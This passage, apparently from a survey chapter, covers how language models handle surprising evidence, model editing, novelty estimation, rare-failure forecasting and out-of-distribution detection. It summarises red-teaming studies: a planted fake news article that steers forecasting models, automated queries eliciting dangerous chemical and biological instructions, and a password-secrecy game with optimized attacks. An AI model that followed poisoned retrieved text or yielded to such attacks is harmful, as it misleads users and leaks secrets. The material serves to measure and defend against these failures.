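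The models in these cases went wrong partly because they misjudged likelihoods. A model has no memory of an event after its training cutoff whether or not the event happened, so the missing memory is no evidence against it. The model should consider how probable the event was before the report, and how likely such a report would be if the event did or didn't happen. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and a report of it would reach the model with probability 0.9 if it occurred. If a false report would arrive with probability 1 in 10,000, the model's credence after the report should be 0.90. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the credence should be 0.47, and at 1 in 100, only 0.08. As with the note "not C" in two different repair shops, the model may not be able to tell from the text alone which of these cases applies.

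### Planted falsehoods

Accepting every report would make a model easy to deceive. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested this by placing an invented news article among the passages that a forecasting system retrieves. The models followed the article and gave the invented event as the reason for their forecasts. The researchers also showed four models 975 passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated. The models couldn't reliably tell invented news from genuine news, and a system that discarded every passage they flagged would have lost at least a third of its genuine news.

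However, when told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it in 94% of cases. This instruction gives each passage a prior of 1/5 and reduces the task to finding the most suspicious one. It seems that the models could detect some difference between real and fabricated passages but couldn't set the right threshold for calling a passage fabricated, which depends on how often fabrications occur.

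Most proposed remedies set in advance whether a model should trust its own knowledge or the text it reads. *FutureBench* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model to trust its own knowledge and to assume that any text contradicting it "is likely wrong". This is reasonable for settled facts, but a model that followed the instruction would reject a true report that a president had left office. Other methods assume that retrieved text is more reliable than the model's memory, so they can lead a model to accept false text over what it correctly remembers.

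*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested such methods on the same questions with correct, incorrect or no context. Each method did well with either correct or incorrect context, but not both. One responds more strongly the more the context changes the model's predictions, but a large change doesn't show whether the context or the model's memory is wrong. The proposed alternative gives the model an explicit prior probability that the context is correct, which the designer can set for each deployment. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) also finds that no single fixed rule lets a model both accept corrections and resist errors. Its method adjusts how much the model relies on memory or context for each word it generates.

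An explicit prior on how often reports are false seems the better starting point. A repair shop could use its records to set this prior for mechanics' notes, but setting one for the open web is harder because the rate of false reports there depends on whether someone is trying to deceive the system.

General knowledge can help a model judge unfamiliar claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes 240 false claims about events after a model's cutoff. By the model's own assessment, it had no reliable basis for judging 108 of them, but it could judge 122 from general knowledge, such as that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips. But true events can also look absurd. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) found that a language model judging videos by their content alone was too sceptical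 of unusual but genuine events.

To handle surprising truths well, a model has to distinguish the improbable from the impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions don't reliably make this distinction, but *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models' internal representations reflect human judgments of how plausible an event is. As in the strategic games, a model may contain information that one way of questioning it doesn't reveal.

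### Changing the weights

When a change in the world is permanent, engineers may prefer to build it into the model. In *model editing*, they alter the weights so that a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is" produces a new answer. They also want related answers to change and unrelated ones to stay the same. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a form of belief revision and that nobody has a clear standard for doing it correctly. The paper lists twelve open problems, several of which are familiar from the theory of updating.

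One problem is that an edit can be true in many ways. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or something else? In principle, the model can answer this by conditioning its prior on the new fact. If it gave "Trudeau is American" a credence of 1 in 1,000 and "Obama is Canadian" 1 in 10,000, and treated these as independent, the first would now be about ten times as probable as the second. But this answer depends on tiny probabilities that nobody had a reason to check. If both probabilities were zero, the model would need a fallback like the one a conditional probability system provides.

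Edits also lack context. An engineer who enters "The Space Needle is in London" gives the model no source or supporting evidence. The edit doesn't indicate whether the building has moved, the engineer is testing the model, or the sentence refers to a different Space Needle. As in the technician's case, the right response depends on how the statement arrived. More radical edits are even harder, and although Hase and colleagues want to be able to test them, nobody can say what else a model should believe if it accepts that the moon is made of cheese.

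They also question whether an edit changes a belief at all. A model might express the beliefs of different characters in different contexts, so it is unclear whose belief the engineer is changing. It can express uncertainty in words or in token probabilities, and an edit may change one without the other. There is also no obvious reason a little extra training on one sentence should trigger whatever process the model uses to revise beliefs when it reads.

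Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on noisy sentences they had generated from facts in the Wikidata database, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit to the language model, they could compare its probabilities for related facts with the exact Bayesian posteriors, which gave them a definite standard. The edits generalized poorly, and the language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones. The researchers could make this comparison only because they knew everything the model had learned from, which they wouldn't know for a commercial model.

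Tests on ordinary pre-trained models support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues cite 2024 work by Roi Cohen and colleagues, which found that editing a fact in a model does not update the facts that depend on it. An assistant edited to say that a supplier has closed might therefore still recommend ordering from it.

How deeply a model believes an implanted fact also seems to depend on how engineers implant it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues found differences in depth among facts implanted by prompting, editing and further training. They graded answers by looking for details that would exist only if the false event had happened, so repeating the edited sentence wasn't enough to show belief. If the event was surprising and the answer didn't mention it, they counted the model as believing the truth.

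Li and colleagues propose a stricter comparison that they haven't yet run. They would train two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then show both the same contradicting evidence. If one model gave up the prediction much sooner, that would reveal a difference that testing their answers immediately after training would miss.

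## Measuring novelty before and during deployment

In most tests of language models, experimenters choose the evidence, so the results show how a model responds to inputs that someone thought of. Before releasing a system, a designer would also like to know how often it will meet unanticipated inputs. The designer can't describe these in advance, but can sometimes estimate how common they will be from how often new kinds of input have appeared so far.

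### The chance that the next input is new

Suppose the repair shop has logged 1,000 inputs and sorted them into kinds, such as reports of a rattle or photographs of burnt parts. Twenty kinds occurred exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of inputs, here 20/1,000, or 2%. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts.

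To see why it works, suppose that one of the 1,000 inputs, picked at random, had arrived last. It would have been new if no other input was of the same kind, which is true of exactly 20 of them. If the order of the inputs carries no information, the input that actually arrived last had the same 2% chance of being new.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let p<sub>j</sub> be the probability of kind j. The chance that n inputs all miss kind j and the next one belongs to it is p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that kind j occurs exactly once in n inputs is np<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>. Summing over kinds gives

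$$P(\text{next is new}) = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{E[\text{kinds seen once}]}{n} = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$$

The two sums differ only in the exponent, so on average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, which is 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 inputs.

A single estimate can be further off than that. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable distribution, the expected squared error is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. With 1,000 inputs, the typical error is then about 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The shop's error will usually be smaller. If another ten kinds occurred exactly twice, the usual approximation gives a typical error of about 0.6 percentage points.

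Small probabilities are harder to estimate in relative terms. If every kind in the log had occurred at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, even though a kind with probability 1 in 2,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in 1,000 inputs. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator guarantees that the ratio of the estimate to the true value will approach 1 as the log grows. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a result that Good–Turing does guarantee this if the probabilities of rarer kinds decrease regularly enough. A designer can do little to check this condition for kinds nobody has seen.

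A related formula, due to Good and Toulmin, estimates how many new kinds will appear in further inputs. If t is the number of further inputs divided by the number so far, and Φ<sub>k</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly k times, the estimate is

$$t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

The shop has seen 20 kinds once, 10 kinds twice, 4 kinds three times and the rest often, so it should expect about 8 new kinds in its next 500 inputs. *Rarity of Singletons Matters &amp; Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the formula can become unstable when t is above 1. For 2,000 further inputs, t is 2, and one kind that the shop has seen 30 times would add minus 2<sup>30</sup>, or about minus a billion, to the forecast number of new kinds. The log therefore supports a forecast for about as many further inputs as it already contains, but not for many times more.

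All these numbers depend on how the shop sorts its inputs. If two notes count as the same kind only when every character matches, nearly every note is new and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only kinds are "note", "photograph" and "reading", the estimate is zero. The designer should sort inputs by the response they call for, but this is hard to do when some inputs are still unknown.

### Credences about novelty as such

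Good–Turing needs a record, whereas a Bayesian needs a credence before there is one. It may seem impossible to have a credence about something one can't describe. Schipper, building on work by Sandy Zabell and others, avoids the problem by leaving out the descriptions. A learner that can't name any future kind can still consider the pattern "the first and third inputs are of one kind and the second is of another". Zabell showed in 1997 that four conditions on such credences nearly determine them:

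1. Two patterns are equally probable if their groups have the same sizes. For example, "the first two inputs match and the third differs" is as probable as "the last two match and the first differs". This is called *partition exchangeability*.
2. No pattern has probability zero.
3. The probability that the next input belongs to a given known kind depends only on how often that kind has occurred and on the total number of inputs.
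4. The probability that the next input is new depends only on how many kinds have appeared and on the total number of inputs.

If there have been n inputs of K kinds, and n<sub>j</sub> of them were of kind j, the credences must then be

$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{\theta + \alpha K}{n+\theta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{kind } j) = \frac{n_j - \alpha}{n+\theta}$$

for some α from 0 up to but not including 1, and some θ greater than −α. A high θ makes novelty more likely from the start. A high α makes each new kind a stronger sign of others to come.

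If the chance that the next input is new depends only on the number of inputs so far, n, then α is zero and the chance is θ/(n + θ), the *Ewens rule*. With θ = 20, this is 95% after one input, 17% after 100, 2.0% after 1,000 and 0.2% after 10,000. With θ = 1, it is only 0.1% after 1,000. With θ = 20, the expected number of kinds in 1,000 inputs is about 79, about 20 of which appear only once. If the log matches these expected counts, the Ewens rule and Good–Turing both give a chance of about 2%.

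Schipper adds a way to find a learner's θ and α from its choices between bets. Under the Ewens rule, the second input is new with probability θ/(1 + θ). A risk-neutral learner that values a bet that pays 1 if this happens at 0.5 therefore has θ = 1, and one that values it at 0.95 has θ = 19. The choices reveal what the learner believes but not whether that belief is a good one.

If a learner is certain of θ, the Ewens rule oddly makes its estimate of novelty depend only on how many inputs it has seen, not on how varied they were. Suppose one shop's first 1,000 inputs were all of the same kind, and another's were all different. With θ = 20, the rule gives both shops a 2% chance that the next input is of a new kind. Good–Turing gives 0% and 100%. The two-parameter rule with α = 0.5 and θ = 1 gives 0.15% and 50%, which seems more sensible. Another solution is to spread credence over several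 values of θ and update it on the record.

These rules also keep the old probability ratios, as reverse Bayesianism requires. If the shop has had 30 rattles and 10 reports of heat, and α is 0.5, the next input is about 3.1 times (29.5/9.5) as likely to be a rattle as a report of heat. A new kind changes n and K but not the counts of the old kinds, so this ratio stays the same. Schipper shows that partition exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee this. It follows from the third condition, which excludes any influence from the number of other kinds.

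In 1973, Theo Kuipers proposed a rule that does change the ratios, in effect by adding λ/K to the count of each known kind. With λ = 6 and only rattles and heat on record, the ratio is 33/13, or 2.54. After a third kind appears, it is 32/12, or 2.67. Schipper thinks that abandoning the old ratios can be reasonable if a discovery changes what earlier events mean, as the mechanic's remark about machines left in the sun did. Drawing one more object from the same source doesn't change what earlier events mean. The ratios are between kinds of *input*, so preserving them doesn't determine how a new kind of report should change the credences in causes A, B and C.

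### When the past stops resembling the future

Good–Turing and these Bayesian rules all depend on exchangeability. Suppose the shop starts repairing a new make of machine, which accounts for 10% of its inputs, all of kinds it has never seen. If each of the other inputs still has a 2% chance of being of a new kind, the overall chance is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.8%. The shop could not have calculated this from its old log, which has no records of the new make.

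A change in users can have the same effect. Mechanics who discover that the assistant accepts photographs may start sending photographs of things other than machines, and someone who wants to confuse it will look for inputs it hasn't seen.

Exchangeability can also fail without any change in the shop's business. One machine with an unusual fault may generate five similar reports in a day. If every new kind of report arrives in a burst like this, hardly any kind will occur exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate will be near zero no matter how often new kinds appear.

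A shop can use the log to partly check the assumption that the order of the inputs carries no information. If the assumption holds, the 20 inputs whose kinds occurred only once should be scattered evenly through the log, and the chance that ten or more of them fall among the last 100 inputs is less than 1 in 100,000. A shop that finds such a cluster should distrust the 2% estimate. An even scatter supports the assumption only for the period the log covers.

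### From a small test to millions of uses

A designer may care more about how badly the system will handle the rarest inputs than about how many inputs will be new. The simplest way to forecast failures is to multiply the failure rate in testing by the expected number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a million uses will produce about 100 failures. But a test of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, and the forecast is then zero.

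In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test input by measuring how close it comes to causing a failure. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that the model's response shows some unwanted behaviour. This probability can be useful even when it is far too small for the behaviour to show up in a few responses. They then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries.

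Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent is multiplied by 2/3 when the queries are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach about 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or 0.002, and one in 100,000 will reach about 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or 0.017. In practice, the researchers convert each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p), which makes the pattern a straight line, and fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test.

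Their main experiment used an automated red-teaming model to write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, mostly measuring the probability that a query would elicit one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

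Those figures are encouraging for such a long extrapolation, but the average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The test queries and the later ones came from the same generator, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the two sets differ.

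In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models. At each model's worst size, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, and larger models weren't consistently better or worse. This was a hard test, since Jones and colleagues never used so few prompts, but it shows that a straight line through the highest scores can be badly wrong on natural data.

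One reason is that a test can miss a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are optimized attacks. A sample of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of containing at least one attack, and a sample of 891 has about a 94% chance. If the sample contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. Drawing the line better won't help if scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about scores on the attacks.

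They also prove that two sources of input can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. A dangerous kind of input with probability 2 in a million has almost no effect on an average, but it has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in a million uses. So a close overall match between test data and real data doesn't show that the forecast is safe.

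Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that the same forecasting method works better on it. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, an early version ruined the models' replies, turning many into strings of asterisks. A gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and left ordinary replies intact. Training also helped when the test and deployment prompts came from different sources, but only because the researchers trained on samples from both, which isn't possible when nobody anticipated the change.

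Repeating the same input can also reveal rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

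Generating so many answers takes a lot of computation, so they use *importance sampling*. They alter the model to make harmful answers common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a kind of answer has probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one. It should appear about 100 times in 500 answers from the altered model, and each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005/500, which is 0.0001, the correct probability. The original model would probably have given no such answer in 500 attempts. In their experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers.

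In the same study, an innocent rewording of one request raised its harm probability in the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 0.19. Angell and colleagues still accurately forecast the worst case among unseen queries from a test set of 30% of their reworded requests. However, they had 25 rewordings of each request and split them at random, so nearly every "unseen" query had another version of the same request in the test set.

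The score used to judge such estimates must be chosen carefully. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster states 1 in a million, the Brier score adds a penalty of only about 0.000001. The logarithmic score has the opposite problem, since its penalty for a stated probability of zero can be infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of proper scores that stay finite at zero and respond to relative errors across several orders of magnitude. A designer can also penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

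Each of these probabilities depends on the source of the inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) states a reference distribution of prompts before estimating how often a model will use extreme amounts of resources. This makes the estimate reproducible, but it applies to real use only to the extent that real prompts resemble the reference distribution.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar input

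Knowing that about 2% of inputs will be new helps the assistant with a particular input only if it can tell whether that input is new. Engineers call this task *out-of-distribution detection*. A detector scores each input for strangeness and flags those above a threshold, often set so that it flags 5% of familiar inputs by mistake. If the new inputs resemble the 95% of familiar inputs that the detector accepts, it will miss all of them.

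More training data can't solve this problem in general. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no method that learns from familiar examples is guaranteed to approach the performance of the best detector in its class, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. This holds as long as the class contains at least two detectors that disagree about what to flag.

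Suppose two shops train their detectors on the same familiar inputs, which include a few blurred photographs. In the first shop, nearly all the unfamiliar inputs are also blurred photographs, so the best detector flags blur. In the second, none are, so the best detector accepts blur. Because the training data are the same, any method will treat blur the same way in both shops and do worse than it could have in one of them.

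According to a second theorem in the same paper, detection can be unlearnable even without overlap if the detectors have limited complexity and the range of possible inputs is unlimited. Roughly, a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be either something new or a familiar kind of input that hadn't yet come up.

Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives methods that work if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always at least some fixed distance apart. It also gives methods for cases where the two don't overlap and either the probabilities vary smoothly or the familiar inputs form a convex region, meaning that any input between two familiar ones is also familiar. Convexity might be a reasonable assumption for a temperature sensor, but it is hard to say what it would mean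 for photographs or mechanics' notes.

The theorems cover every possible alternative, so a detector can still perform well on the ones that actually occur. *A Closer Look* describes existing detectors as working reasonably well in practice, but *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the detectors of that time did little better than chance on realistic, high-resolution images. Methods have changed a great deal since then, but benchmark results still need caution because each one measures performance only on unfamiliar inputs that somebody chose.

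A detector that does well on a benchmark can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of new inputs and flags 5% of familiar ones. Among 1,000 inputs, 20 of them new, it will flag 16 new inputs and 49 familiar ones. Only about a quarter of its alarms are correct, and it misses four of the new inputs.

A novelty detector cannot detect a new cause if the inputs look ordinary. For example, it will miss a new kind of wiring fault that produces a normal pattern of heat and rattles.

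### Betting that nothing has changed

A run of strange inputs suggests that the world has changed, though a single one may mean very little. If the shop compares the recent rate of novelty with the old one every week for years, using an ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will almost certainly get a false alarm.

A *test by betting* avoids this. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the assumption that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the assumption were true. If the bettor becomes rich, the assumption is probably false.

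Suppose the assumption is that each input has a 2% chance of being of a new kind, regardless of earlier inputs, and the bettor thinks the chance may have risen to 10%. Each input of a new kind multiplies the bettor's capital by 0.10/0.02, or 5, and each familiar input multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. If the chance is still 2%, the average factor is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918, which is 1, so the bet is fair.

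Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a bettor rarely gets rich. Let q be the probability that the capital ever reaches 20, and suppose the bettor stops as soon as it does. The bets are fair and the capital can't go below zero, so its average can't exceed the starting stake of 1. The cases in which it reaches 20 contribute at least 20q to that average, so q is at most 1/20, or 5%. This 5% limit applies over the whole life of the system, so the shop can check the capital after every input.

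If the chance of a new kind has risen to 10%, the capital grows by about 9% per input in the long run and reaches 20 after an average of roughly 45 inputs.

In practice, the shop doesn't know that the old rate was exactly 2%. Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman proposed a version in 2003 that assumes only exchangeability. It ranks each input by strangeness among all inputs so far, breaking ties at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, each one is equally likely to have any rank, whatever the earlier ranks were. The bettor can, for example, multiply the capital by 5 when an input is among the strangest tenth and by 5/9 otherwise. The average factor is again 1, apart from a small rounding correction early on. Unlike adaptive conformal inference, this test doesn't require knowing the true cause of each fault.

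Tests by betting miss changes that don't affect the quantity being bet on. If wiring faults start to produce the same readings that worn bearings used to, for example, a bet on the inputs won't detect the change, because the inputs look the same and only the right response to them is different. A bet that novelty has increased also misses a decrease, because it loses money when novelty falls.

This method is also slow to detect changes that come late. After 1,000 inputs at the old rate, the bettor in the 2% example will typically have about 10<sup>−22</sup> of the original stake left. If the rate then rises to 10%, the bettor will need about 650 more inputs to reach 20 times the original stake. The usual remedy is to divide the stake into, say, 2,000 equal parts and start a new bet with one part at each input. The bet that starts when the rate changes must grow by a factor of 40,000, which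 takes only about 135 inputs. The 5% limit still holds because the total comes from fair bets.

The ranking version can miss slow changes, because each new input joins the record used to rank later ones. If photographs become slightly darker every week, no single photograph may look strange beside the recent ones. The test also cannot detect a change that was complete before testing began. And if only one input is new, the capital grows by a factor of 5 and then shrinks again, even though that input may be the one that matters.

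A large capital shows that something has changed, and the winning bet suggests what, but someone has to inspect the inputs to learn more. The table lists what each method estimates, what it assumes, and whether it helps determine what the novel evidence contains or how the system should respond to it.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | Content of the novel evidence? | Right response to it? |
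|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing | The chance that the next input is of a new kind | Exchangeable inputs and a fixed way of sorting them into kinds | No | No |
| Ewens and two-parameter rules | A credence that the next input is new, and credences in the known kinds | Partition exchangeability, further symmetry conditions, and values for θ and α | No | No, though they fix how to rescale predictions of the known kinds |
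| Extrapolation from the highest risk scores | The worst case among many more inputs than the test contained | Test inputs from the same source as real ones, no important kind missing, and a regular pattern in the highest scores | Only which test inputs came closest to failure | No |
| Importance sampling | The probability of a rare output for a given input | An altered model that can produce the same outputs, and a reliable judge of failure | Shows examples of the bad outputs, but someone must supply the inputs | No |
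| Out-of-distribution detector | Whether a particular input is unfamiliar | Unfamiliar inputs that differ from familiar ones in a way the score registers | Only that the input looks strange | No; the designer has to decide what follows a flag |
| Test by betting | How strong the evidence is that the inputs have changed | Fair odds if nothing has changed, and a bet on something the change affects | Only a hint, from which bet won | No |
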